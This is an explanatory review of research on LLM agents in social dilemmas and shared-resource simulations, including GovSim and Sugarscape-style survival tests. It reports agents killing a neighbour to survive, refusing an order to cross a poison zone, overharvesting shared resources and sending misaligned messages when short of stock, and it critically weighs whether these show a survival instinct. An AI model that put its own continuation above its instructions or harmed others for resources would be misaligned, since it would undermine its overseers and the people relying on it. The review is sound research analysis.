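# Individual survival and group welfare in societies of AI agents

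## Social dilemmas and survival pressure

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, repeatedly reads a situation, chooses an action and sees the result. The action may be writing a line of code, making a purchase, messaging another agent or, in a simulation, taking a number of fish from a lake. When several agents share a budget, server or food supply, each agent's actions affect what is available to the others. Researchers build small artificial societies of these agents, often with a rule that an agent with too few resources stops operating, and measure how well the individual agents and the group do.

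What is good for one agent can be bad for the group. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, describe many AI assistants that send requests to one online service with limited capacity. Each assistant serves its own user best by sending a lot of requests, but if too many do so, the service slows down for everybody. They report that something similar has already happened with programs that collect training data for LLMs, which sent so much traffic to small code-hosting websites that some went down.

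### The structure of a social dilemma

The psychologist Robyn Dawes gave a standard definition of a social dilemma in *Social Dilemmas* (1980). Each individual gets a higher payoff from defecting than from cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all of them get less if all defect than if all cooperate. Defecting means taking the self-serving option, and cooperating means taking the one that serves the group.

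The smallest case has two players and goes by the name of the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story about prison sentences to make it easier to follow, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* recounts. The political economist Elinor Ostrom moved it to a pasture. In Ostrom (1990), in *Reflections on the Commons*, two herders share a meadow that can feed a limited number of animals. A herder cooperates by grazing half that number and defects by grazing as many as it can sell at a profit. The payoffs, with herder A's first, are these:

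| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 10, 10 | −1, 11 |
| **A defects** | 11, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B cooperates, A gets 11 instead of 10 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 instead of −1 by defecting too. A does better by defecting either way, and the same holds for B, so two self-interested herders both defect and get nothing, when they could have had 10 each by cooperating.

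The public goods game is a social dilemma for larger groups. Each of *n* players has one unit and either keeps it or contributes it to a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by a factor *k* and divides it equally among all the players, including those who contributed nothing. With *c* contributors, a contributor receives *kc/n* and a free-rider ends up with *kc/n* + 1. A player gets back only *k/n* of each unit they contribute, so a selfish player loses by contributing whenever *k* is smaller than *n*, even though the group gains whenever *k* is larger than 1. With five players and a factor of 2, everyone gets 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, while a lone free-rider among four contributors gets 2.6.

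Most simulations in this field use a common-pool resource, a shared stock that anyone in the group can draw on, leaving less for the others. Fisheries, groundwater and pastures are the usual examples. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) separates the stock of such a resource from its flow, the new growth that users can harvest. The flow depends on the stock, so heavy use now reduces later harvests. The sustainable yield is the largest amount the group can take each round without shrinking the stock over time.

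### Five agents and a lake

Suppose five agents share a lake with 100 units of fish. After each round's harvest, the remaining fish double, up to a limit of 100. GovSim, the best-known fishery simulation with LLM agents, uses the same numbers. The sustainable yield of the full lake is 50 units, or 10 per agent, because that is the most the group can take and still have the stock grow back to 100. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024), which introduced GovSim, gives the general rule as *f* = max{*x* : *g*(*h* − *x*) ≥ *h*}, where *h* is the current stock and *g* is the growth factor. With doubling, *f* is half the current stock.

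If one agent takes 20 instead of 10, the group harvests 60, the remaining 40 double to 80, and the lake is 20 short of full. To refill it, the five must take only 30 in the next round instead of 50. If they share this cut equally, each gives up 4. The agent that overdrew has gained 10 and given up 4, so it is 6 ahead, while each of the others is 4 behind and the group as a whole is 10 behind.

This is a social dilemma in Dawes's strict sense if the lake lasts for two rounds, each agent takes either 10 or 20 in the first, and all five split what they find in the second. Let *d* be the number of other agents that take 20. An agent that takes 10 ends up with 30 − 4*d*, and an agent that takes 20 ends up with 36 − 4*d*, so taking 20 is always better by 6. But if all five take 20, the lake is empty after one round and each ends up with 20, instead of the 30 each would have had if all had taken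 10. The game is also equivalent to a public goods game, because leaving ten fish in the water has the same effect as paying ten units into a fund that doubles them and splits them equally among the five agents.

### When each agent needs a minimum

So far, a small catch has only meant a small payoff. Now suppose each agent needs a certain catch every round, cannot save any for later, and permanently stops operating if it gets less. The difficulty of the problem depends on how the agents' total need compares with the yield of 50.

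If each of the five agents needs 8 units, the group needs 40, which is less than the 50 the lake can give. If each needs 10, the group needs all 50 and has nothing to spare. If each needs 12, the group needs 60, which is 10 more than the lake can give, so the lake can feed only four of them (48 units).

When every agent takes 10, all five live and the lake refills, whether they have slack or need all 10 to survive. But a group with slack can absorb more error. The single overdraft described earlier left 80 fish in the lake, with a sustainable yield of 40. Agents that need 8 each can live on that indefinitely, though they no longer have any slack. Agents that need 10 each keep taking 50 in total, which reduces the stock to 60 and then to 20, so in the fourth round there are only 4 fish for each agent and the group dies out because one agent took ten extra. Saving those ten fish and living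 on them for a round would not have helped, because they would have become twenty if left in the lake.

In a shortfall, equal restraint cannot keep all five agents operating. If each takes the 12 it needs, the stock falls from 100 to 80 to 40, and in the third round nobody gets enough. If each takes only 10, all five stop operating in the first round even though the lake is still full. By harvest alone, the group can last only if one agent gets nothing and the other four take 12 each. Delay reduces the number that can be sustained, because after a single round in which all five take 12, the lake stands at 80 and yields 40, which is enough for only three.

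The other solutions are to lower the need or to bring in supplies from elsewhere. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested LLM agents in versions of all three cases. Each of five agents needs 7 units a round, 35 in total. The easiest fishery yields 50. In the middle one, the lake's capacity shrinks until it yields 32.5, and the early surplus just covers the shortfall. In the harshest, the yield falls to 28, exactly enough for four agents, and a fifth can survive only with resources from outside the lake.

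A shortfall thus changes who is in conflict with whom. When resources are more than enough or just enough, the danger to everyone is an agent that takes more than its share. In a shortfall, even an equal share is too little to survive on, and the group's interest conflicts with the survival of one particular member.

### Three kinds of survival pressure

When an agent in Rehm's fishery catches less than 7, it covers the shortfall from its savings. If its savings are too small, the agent is permanently retired. This rule is part of the simulated world and applies whatever the agent's instructions are.

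In other studies the pressure comes from the instructions. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) had LLM agents play small electricity producers that share an energy reserve. The study instructed each agent to maximise its own operational continuity and did not tell it to look after the reserve. An agent that overdraws is therefore partly doing what the experimenters asked. Its behaviour is evidence about what that objective leads to in a group, but only weak evidence that the model has its own urge to survive.

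The remaining kind is selection among strategies, which can happen without any agent starving. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant that runs on a particular model and has either a selfish or a collective attitude. Users compare payoffs and tend to copy the setups that earn more. A strategy disappears when no user runs it.

Selection differs from hunger because it depends on relative success. In the two-round lake example, if four agents take 20 and one takes 10, the four end up with 24 each and the restrained one with 14. All five would have had 30 each if everyone had held back, but a user looking for a good strategy sees that the overdrawers did better than the restrained agent and copies them. A richer neighbour is therefore a threat under selection, while an agent that only has to cover a fixed need can ignore one as long as the lake isn't depleted.

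### Why a selfish agent might hold back

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma looks hopeless partly because the game is played only once. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981), the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton studied what changes when the same two players may meet again. If both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. Cooperating in the round before then can't earn cooperation in the last one, so neither has a reason to cooperate there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Axelrod and Hamilton instead assumed that after each round there is a probability *w* of another. A player can then reward cooperation with cooperation and answer defection with defection.

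In Ostrom's herder game, even a small chance of another round can be enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose that each round is followed by another with probability *w*, and that B cooperates until A defects, then always defects. If A always cooperates, its expected total is 10 + 10*w* + 10*w*² + …, or 10/(1 − *w*). If A defects, it gets 11 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating therefore gives A more when *w* exceeds 1/11. Patience has the same effect as the chance of another round, so a player who values the next round's payoff at 90 percent of this round's acts as if the next round had a 90 percent chance of taking place.

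The lake is a harder case because there is more to grab. While the other four take 10 each, one agent could take the remaining 60 and leave nothing. It would give up 10 a round by doing so, so it does better by holding back only if it expects more than six rounds (*w* above 5/6). Small overdrafts are harder to deter. If one agent takes 20 and the others respond by letting the lake refill and sharing the lost catch, the overdrawer comes out ahead each time, however long the game lasts. Repetition deters it only if the others direct their response at the overdrawer or abandon their own restraint. If they abandon restraint and all five empty the lake in the next round, each gets 16 units. The overdrawer then gets 20 + 16*w* instead of 10/(1 − *w*), so restraint is the better choice once *w* is above roughly 0.68.

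The folk theorems of game theory show that selfish players can sustain cooperation if they give enough weight to the future. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed benchmarks along these lines for their energy reserve. The theorems establish that restraint can be stable, but not that a group will reach it. A group in which everyone overdraws can be just as stable, because nobody gains by being the only one to hold back. The argument also applies only to agents that can survive while holding back. An agent that needs 12 to survive and takes 10 will not reach the later rounds.

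### Hardin's pessimism and Ostrom's reply

The best-known statement of the problem is *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), by the biologist Garrett Hardin, which is mainly about human population growth. In it, herdsmen share a pasture that is open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal gets nearly all of the benefit, about +1, and bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing. He therefore keeps adding animals, as do all the others, and Hardin concludes that "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." Dawes noted that Hardin's calculation omits a condition, since there is a dilemma only if the total damage is greater than the herdsman's gain. He gave an example that meets this condition, in which ten bulls on a pasture weigh 1,000 pounds each, but eleven weigh 900 each. The owner of the extra bull goes from 1,000 pounds to 1,800, while the whole herd shrinks from 10,000 to 9,900. The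 lake example also meets the condition, with 10 gained and 20 lost.

Hardin argued that appeals to conscience fail because people who respond to them hold back while those who don't get ahead, so conscience dies out over the generations. He added that this holds whether people inherit conscience or learn it, so the argument also applies to users who copy one another's AI assistants. He proposed private property where the resource can be fenced, and laws and taxes where it cannot, which he summed up as "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". He later narrowed his claim in his Econlib entry, *The Tragedy of the Commons*, writing that an "unmanaged" commons ends in ruin.

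Ostrom accepted the logic of the prisoner's dilemma but disputed its use in policy. She argued that people who share a fishery, unlike prisoners in jail, can often change their situation, and that policymakers should check whether they can instead of assuming they can't. Her example is the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about 100 fishers were fighting, sometimes violently, over the good spots by the early 1970s. Over a decade of trial and error, members of the local cooperative worked out a rotation. Every September the fishers draw lots for named locations. Each day everyone moves one location east until January, and one location west after that. Cheating is hard because the fisher whose turn it is at a good spot will arrive early and defend it. The fishers have settled the few violations at the coffeehouse.

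Ostrom's book covers cases where this failed as well as cases where it worked, and she argues that the capacity to escape a dilemma varies from case to case. Hardin's herdsmen are a special case in which people cannot make or enforce an agreement. With LLM agents, the experimenter decides how closely they resemble those herdsmen. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' agents cannot communicate or see what the others have withdrawn, GovSim's agents talk after every harvest, and Rehm's can write laws and vote on them.

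### What counts as doing well

"Collective welfare" can mean the total payoff, the number of agents still operating, the state of the resource or the equality of shares. Willis and colleagues use the total payoff over all players and rounds. Piatti and colleagues also report efficiency, which is the total harvest as a share of the largest sustainable harvest, and equality, which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' total harvests. Equality is 1 when all agents have harvested the same amount and falls as their totals differ more.

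The lake example shows how much these measures can differ. The table covers twelve rounds under different needs and harvests. An agent that gets nothing still counts as a member, with a total of zero.

| Need and harvest per agent | Total harvest | Agents left | Final stock | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need 8, all take 10 | 600 | 5 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Need 8, one takes 18, four take 8 | 600 | 5 | 100 | 0.84 |
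| Need 12, all take 12 while they can | 160 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Need 12, all take 10 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Need 12, one gets nothing, four take 12 | 576 | 4 | 100 | 0.80 |

In the shortfall, the two perfectly equal outcomes are the ones where every agent stops operating. The lake is in perfect health in one of them. The outcome with the most survivors and the largest harvest is the least equal in the table.

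The word "survival" needs care for the same reason. For Piatti and colleagues, the survival rate is the share of runs in which the resource lasts all twelve months, so it describes the lake rather than the agents. Rehm's main measure, intact-community survival, requires twelve completed rounds in which no agent retires through poverty, but it allows deliberate removal. A group of five can therefore still count as "intact" if it votes one member out and keeps the other four out of poverty, but not if it lets that same member retire through poverty.

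In 2017, Perolat and colleagues studied groups of agents that learned by trial and error, without a language model, and concluded that no single number can describe such a group. The agents gathered apples, which grew back faster where more apples were left nearby, and could hit one another with a beam that removed the target for 25 steps. The researchers measured efficiency, equality, sustainability (how late in a run, on average, agents collected their apples) and peace (how little time agents spent removed). In the later part of training, peace fell steadily while efficiency and sustainability rose. The agents were removing one another from the game, which left fewer of them harvesting at any moment and gave the apples time to grow back.

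## Scarcity and aggression in foraging simulations

Perolat and colleagues' agents learned to shoot one another without being told to. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) had reported the same behavior a few months earlier, in a simpler game, and linked it to a shortage of food. Both groups used agents that start with no habits and learn only from reward. LLM agents differ because a language model has been trained on a great deal of human writing about hunger, fighting and sharing before it makes its first move, so a result about one kind of agent is weak evidence about the other.

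### How learners came to attack

In Leibo and colleagues' game, Gathering, two agents move around a grid and collect apples. Each apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a fixed number of steps. An agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and a rival that takes two hits drops out of the game for a set time. Hitting a rival earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself for a while.

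The agents learned by deep reinforcement learning. Each began by acting at random, and training gradually made its neural network more likely to choose actions that had led to more apples. Agents in Gathering cannot starve, so survival does not affect the result. The researchers varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a hit kept a rival out. After 40 million training steps, they counted how often the agents fired. Agents fired often when apples grew back slowly or a hit removed a rival for a long time, and less often when apples were plentiful or the removal was short.

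A simplified calculation shows why scarcity can encourage aggression. Suppose an agent can pick at most one apple per step, and an attack takes five steps of chasing and aiming and removes the rival for 25 steps. If one apple grows per step and two agents share the apples equally, the attacker loses 2.5 apples by not picking during the attack, then gains an extra 12.5 while the rival is gone. If two apples grow per step, both agents are already picking as fast as they can, so the attacker gives up five apples and gains nothing. Leibo and colleagues observed that agents had no motive to attack when apples were abundant.

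If apples are scarcer still, with one growing every two steps, an attacker gives up 1.25 apples and gains 6.25, the same five-to-one ratio as before. In this simplified version, attacking becomes worthwhile once apples are scarce enough for a single agent to take everything that grows, and further scarcity doesn't raise that ratio.

Agents that gave more weight to future rewards also attacked more, because an attack takes time now and brings its reward later. In the repeated lake game, by contrast, the same patience makes restraint worthwhile. Agents with larger neural networks attacked more too, which Leibo and colleagues explain by noting that aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In their second game, Wolfpack, hunting together was the harder behavior to learn, and larger networks made the agents more cooperative.

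### When fighting protects the food supply

Apples in Gathering grow back regardless of how many others are left, so greedy agents can't ruin the supply. Perolat and colleagues designed a game where overharvesting can permanently strip an area, because an apple never grows back if there are no others within two squares. With one or two apples nearby, the chance of regrowth is 1 percent per step, and it rises to 10 percent with more than four.

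The twelve agents went through three phases. For roughly the first 900 episodes they moved at random, ate the apples they came across and learned not to use the beam, since it did nothing for them. Then they became good at harvesting. At the worst point they stripped the map about halfway through each episode and collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. From around episode 1,500 they learned to hit rivals when few apples were left, to save one for themselves. They then began to do this when more and more apples were left, until the fighting no longer depended on the scarcity that had started it.

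The apples recovered only with the help of this fighting. When the researchers switched off the beam in a comparison run, the agents often used up the apples before the episode ended. But it suited each agent to fight more than the group needed. Late in training, an agent did better by using the beam whatever the others did, while the total harvest was highest when seven agents did not use it.

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents had a beam. It took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested sustainably inside it, while the other eleven depleted most of the remaining map. When all twelve had beams, inequality was greatest on maps where walls made a region easy to defend.

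### Guilt, envy and fines

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave learning agents a stake in how the others were doing. They borrowed a formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which an agent's satisfaction depends on its own reward *r*ᵢ and on the gaps between its reward and everyone else's:

*U*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (*α*/(*N* − 1)) Σ max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0) − (*β*/(*N* − 1)) Σ max(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, 0)

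The sums run over all the other agents *j*. The *α* term penalises having less than others, which the researchers loosely call envy, and the *β* term penalises having more, which they call guilt. They got their best results with *α* = 5 and *β* = 0.05. If one of five agents has 10 apples and the rest have 5, these values give the rich agent a satisfaction of 9.75 and each of the others −1.25. Because agents collect rewards at different times during a game, the researchers compared smoothed totals of recent rewards instead of individual rewards.

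They tested the idea in two games with a beam that fines agents instead of removing them. Each hit takes 1 point from the agent that fires and 50 from the target. The first game, Harvest, is a version of the shared apple field. One envious agent among five was enough to keep the field productive, because it fined the others when they overharvested. But the fines also destroyed a huge amount of reward.

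In the second game, Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard and clear waste from the water supply. Envy did not help here, since punishing a free-rider doesn't show it how to clean. Guilt did help, and in groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned consistently. But guilt worked only when most of the group had it, because selfish agents could exploit the guilty ones. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt signal, its benefit disappeared, which suggests that guilt works by immediately penalizing an act whose damage comes later.

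The number of attacks is a poor measure of harm to the group, because shooting a rival is a way to take its food in Gathering but can be a way to enforce restraint in Harvest.

### Language models as programmers of the agents

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), language models wrote programs for the same games instead of playing them. Each model wrote a program that all ten agents ran, and revised it three times after seeing the results. The models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were always instructed to maximise the reward per agent. In one condition they saw only the average reward, and in the other they also saw scores for efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace.

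In Gathering, the best programs collected 4.59 apples per step across the group, compared with 0.77 for a conventional learner and 1.29 for a simple program that walks to the nearest apple. Gallego examined representative code. A program written with access to the social scores assigned each agent the apples it could reach first, and no agent ever fired. A program written from reward alone divided the map into strips, but also contained rules for finishing off a rival after a first hit, chasing wounded rivals within eight squares and fleeing when under threat.

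This combat code had little use, because every rival was running the same program and the aim was to raise the average. It also hardly affected how many apples the programs collected. Gemini's programs collected 4.59 apples per step with the social scores and 4.58 without them, and Claude's collected 3.53 and 3.47. The prompt mentioned a beam that removes rivals, and the models may have written what programs for such games usually contain.

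In a follow-up, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) notes explicitly that when one program controls everyone, no agent can choose to gain at another's expense, so the dilemma becomes a coordination problem. An AI research agent rewrote the prompts and tools that the programming model used. When the goal in Cleanup was the largest total, the Gemini programs assigned cleaning to fixed agents, and the worst-off agent scored −211 on average. When the goal was to help the worst-off agent, the agents took turns cleaning, much as the fishers at Alanya rotate their fishing spots. The worst-off agent then scored 290, and total efficiency fell only from 3.20 to 3.16. With Claude's programs, the same change of goal reduced efficiency more, from 3.12 to 2.57.

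### A Sugarscape for LLM agents

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) had language models choose the moves of simulated agents that could die. They based the agents' world on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation by Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell in which simple agents compete for resources.

The agents live on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and stepping onto an energy source gives 50. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can give energy to a neighbour, use 150 units to produce a new agent, or attack, which kills a neighbour and takes its energy. The prompt includes these rules, with the option to "attack and kill", but doesn't give the agent any goal. At each step, the agent describes its "thoughts and feelings" before it chooses an action.

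When food was plentiful and agents could not attack or share, the population of GPT-4o-mini agents grew exponentially. In larger runs with up to 60 agents and all actions allowed, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents also attacked, while GPT-4.1-mini agents reproduced a lot and shared little.

The figure of more than 80 percent comes from a much harsher test, in which two agents stand next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. In the terms of the lake example, the sustainable yield is zero, which is the most extreme shortfall possible. If both agents stay put, each lives for about 20 steps. If one immediately kills the other, it lives for about 40. The total time lived is about the same either way, so the killer gains only about as much time as the other agent loses.

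In the treasure task, the agent was told to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. One version had a safe path. In the other, the agent had to cross a poison zone, and its prompt included a warning that it would die soon after stepping in. The table gives the share of trials with each result.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared energy | Complied, safe path | Complied, poison |
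|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Only GPT-4o had an attack rate above 80 percent, though Masumori and Ikegami attribute such rates to "the strongest models". Five of the eight models never attacked, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, so their conclusion that larger models are more aggressive is hard to accept. The reported fall in compliance from 100 to 33 percent also occurred in only three models, while three others complied every time.

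The samples are also tiny. Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, and the spreads reported for sharing match six trials per model. GPT-4o therefore attacked in five of six trials, which is compatible with a true rate between about 36 and 99 percent. Zero attacks in six trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 46 percent. The runs with plentiful food differ from the two-agent test in almost every other respect, so the two can't be combined to plot aggression against scarcity.

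### Instinct or familiar story

Masumori and Ikegami call the agents' behavior a survival instinct. The argument for this label is that nobody told the agents to stay alive, yet some killed and some abandoned a task when their energy or safety was at stake. They also gave survival as their reason, as when one agent wrote to its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

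A simpler reading is that the models are continuing a familiar kind of story. Language models continue text in ways that fit what came before, and a prompt about dwindling energy, death and a neighbour one may kill resembles the opening of a story that could end in murder or in sharing the last of the food. On this reading, the models differ because their training makes different endings likely, and none of them needs to have a drive to keep running.

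If a single survival instinct drove behaviour in both tests, the models that killed to survive should also be the ones that refused to cross the poison. GPT-4o fits this pattern, but Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials and always obeyed the order to cross the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and usually gave energy away, yet it turned back from the poison in four of six trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro may put obedience above survival, and Claude 3.5 Haiku may put kindness to a neighbour above it, but "instinct" no longer explains much if every model needs its own ranking of motives.

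The concept of survival-oriented behaviour is also very broad. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that every model showed some form of it, and they count reproduction and sharing as well as killing. But an agent shortens its own life when it spends 150 units on offspring or gives food to a rival while starving. If both hoarding and giving count as evidence, it is hard to see what behaviour would count against the claim.

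The wording test is weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" left the payoffs unchanged but reduced GPT-4o's attacks from five of six trials to one of six. The researchers suggest that its aggression in the original test may therefore reflect a genuine survival instinct rather than strategic play. The story reading explains the drop at least as well, since a new opening leads to a different continuation. Chance would also produce a gap this large about 8 percent of the time. On the other hand, Masumori and Ikegami found similar behaviour when they replaced "attack and kill" with milder wording. This is some evidence that the word "kill" wasn't responsible, but they left the rest of the story in place. A sharper test would keep every number the same but call energy "credits" and death "the end of the session".

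Another problem with the poison result is that refusing to enter may reflect good judgement about the task as much as self-preservation. Models that always complied advanced 6.7 squares on average, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe path. If they died partway, an agent lost nothing by refusing, because it could not have reached the treasure anyway.

The researchers trace the behaviour to human writing but leave open whether it reflects real goals or pattern matching. The victim dies either way, but a real drive should persist when the prompt's wording changes, while a habit of continuing stories should change with it. If the behaviour is such a habit, a reassuring result under one prompt would be little reassurance about another. On this evidence, pattern matching is the more likely explanation, mainly because the models behave so inconsistently from one test to the next.

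### Does moderate pressure bring out cooperation?

Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, varied scarcity in steps. The title refers to a 1908 study of mice by Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, which became the basis for the idea that performance rises with stress up to a point and then falls. Pasichnyk claims that cooperation among LLM agents follows the same inverted U.

Sixteen agents, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, live on a 9-by-9 grid. They can gather food and tokens, move, attack, trade, rest or train. Every agent uses food each turn as upkeep and dies when it runs out. In the main experiment, upkeep ranged from 2 to 7 while the number of food sites stayed the same. Pasichnyk measured cooperation by the number of completed trades. The table shows one run per upkeep level. The rates in the last three columns are based on the number of actions the agents took,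 which falls steeply as they die.

| Upkeep | Completed trades | All actions | Completed trades per 100 actions | Trade offers, % of actions | Attacks | Attacks, % of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 648 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 76 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 12 | 537 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 63 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 29 | 419 | 6.9 | 8.4 | 61 | 14.6 |
| 6 | 16 | 308 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 39 | 12.7 |
| 7 | 8 | 201 | 4.0 | 9.5 | 19 | 9.5 |

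The number of completed trades rises and then falls, but the peak comes from a single run. Two runs at upkeep 2 gave 11 and 12 trades, which Pasichnyk takes as a sign that runs vary little. Earlier runs at the same upkeep, with the same number of food and token sites, gave 0, 4 and 37. They used an older version of the simulation, so the comparison is imperfect, but they differed by more than the whole rise and fall.

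Much of the fall in completed trades at high upkeep comes from agents dying. At upkeep 7 the game lasted only 20 turns, compared with 60 at upkeep 5. The few agents still alive offered trades more often than at any other level, but completed fewer of them. Completed trades per action also peaked at upkeep 5, but were more than twice as common at upkeep 7 as at upkeep 2. The data are therefore compatible with a hump-shaped relationship between scarcity and cooperation, but also with cooperation that rises with scarcity until most potential partners are dead. One run per level is not enough to distinguish between these explanations, and Pasichnyk acknowledges that no significance test is possible.

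Even the supposedly comfortable setting, with the lowest upkeep, is short of food. Eight food sites that each regrow 3 units per turn supply at most 24, while sixteen agents with an upkeep of 2 need 32. In the long run, that supply can feed only twelve agents, and at upkeep 7 only three. The main experiment therefore compares degrees of shortfall and never tests a surplus. Trade is also an odd measure of cooperation here, because an exchange that benefits both sides requires no sacrifice from either.

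Pasichnyk also reports that agents under extreme pressure only moved, but movement made up between 56 and 68 percent of actions in those runs. The harshest run, at upkeep 15, still had one trade and four attacks in five turns. The extreme-pressure runs also had fewer food sites, so upkeep was not the only thing that changed. In another run, agents competed to reproduce and made no attacks, but this was a single run with a different map and rules.

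The prompt in this study gave no advice on strategy, but it opened by telling each agent that it was in a "survival arena". Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents then attacked dozens of times per run, whereas neither of the Claude models in Masumori and Ikegami's two-agent test ever attacked. This difference is consistent with the framing having an effect, but it doesn't prove that the word "arena" mattered, because the models and rules also differed.

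### Does more scarcity steadily mean more aggression?

In the evidence so far, aggression does not rise steadily with scarcity. In Gathering, shortage encouraged attacks, but the simplified calculation suggests a threshold rather than a steady increase. In the commons game, agents that had learned to fight when apples were scarce kept fighting when they weren't. In Pasichnyk's main experiment, the number of attacks fell from 76 to 19 as upkeep rose because fewer agents were alive to attack, while the share of actions that were attacks stayed between roughly 10 and 15 percent. In an earlier set of single runs at lower upkeep, attacks increased from 6 to 16 to 22 as upkeep went from 0 to 1 to 2. A rise followed by a collapse would fit both sets of results, but nobody has run the repeated trials needed to establish it.

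Better designs are appearing. *MicroVerse* (2026) describes a simulation in which each agent loses 1, 2 or 3 units of water per time step while the other resource settings stay fixed. A simple program with perfect navigation survived all 300 steps, which shows that agents can survive under these settings. Pasichnyk's arena lacked this check. The researchers also warn that language models' behavior may not change steadily as scarcity rises. In *The Energy Society* (2026), for instance, two of the five agents did better at hard jobs after the number of available jobs was halved.

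Scarcity can also cause harm without any fighting. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied agents that decide at each step whether to try to use a resource with limited capacity, which is overloaded if too many try at once. When the resource was scarce, mixing different models and letting agents learn from reward both made dangerous overloads more likely, while the formation of tribes made them less likely.

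Scarcity may also make agents dishonest. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that in a simulated market, the odds of an agent sending a misaligned message were 1.58 times as high when its stock was low. But the ratio fell to between 1.31 and 1.36 when other AI models judged the messages, and under a stricter combination of three judges it was 1.10, which is compatible with no effect. Even if the link is real, the data cannot show whether the agents lied to get supplies or just stopped checking their facts when they were short of stock.

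## The GovSim fishery and the collapse of shared resources

Scarcity set agents against one another in the foraging simulations, but it isn't the problem in GovSim. Agents there cannot starve, their resource regrows quickly, they can talk after every harvest, and each would earn six times as much if all of them limited their harvests as they would if none did. Most of the language models that Piatti and colleagues tested in 2024 still destroyed the resource, usually in the first month.

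### A month at the lake

Five agents called John, Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke, all running on the same model, fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. At the start of each month, every agent privately names a catch between 0 and 100 tons. If the requests exceed the current stock, the program hands out the fish one ton at a time, at random, to agents that still want more. A message from a "mayor" then lists what everyone caught, and the agents discuss it in a group chat and write down what they want to remember. Finally, the remaining fish double. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses and nobody can fish again. Otherwise the run ends after twelve months.

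Each agent's goal is to "optimize his income in the long run", and each ton of fish earns a thousand dollars. The instructions include nothing about the other agents' welfare or a final month. Piatti and colleagues tried not to nudge the agents towards greed or cooperation, but the stated goal is still selfish, though long-term. An agent ends the year with 120 tons if everyone in the group takes 10 tons a month, but gets an average of 20 tons if the group empties the lake at once.

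Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds decide how many flocks to graze on 100 hectares of grass. In the other, factory owners decide how many pallets of widgets to make, and each pallet pollutes 1 percent of a river.

### Results from 2024

Each model had five runs per scenario, and only five models ever got a resource through all twelve months, which is what the survival rate counts:

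| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Survival rate, all 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 53.3% |
| Claude-3 Opus | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6.7% |

Eight of the other models emptied the lake in the first month of every run, before the agents had exchanged a word.

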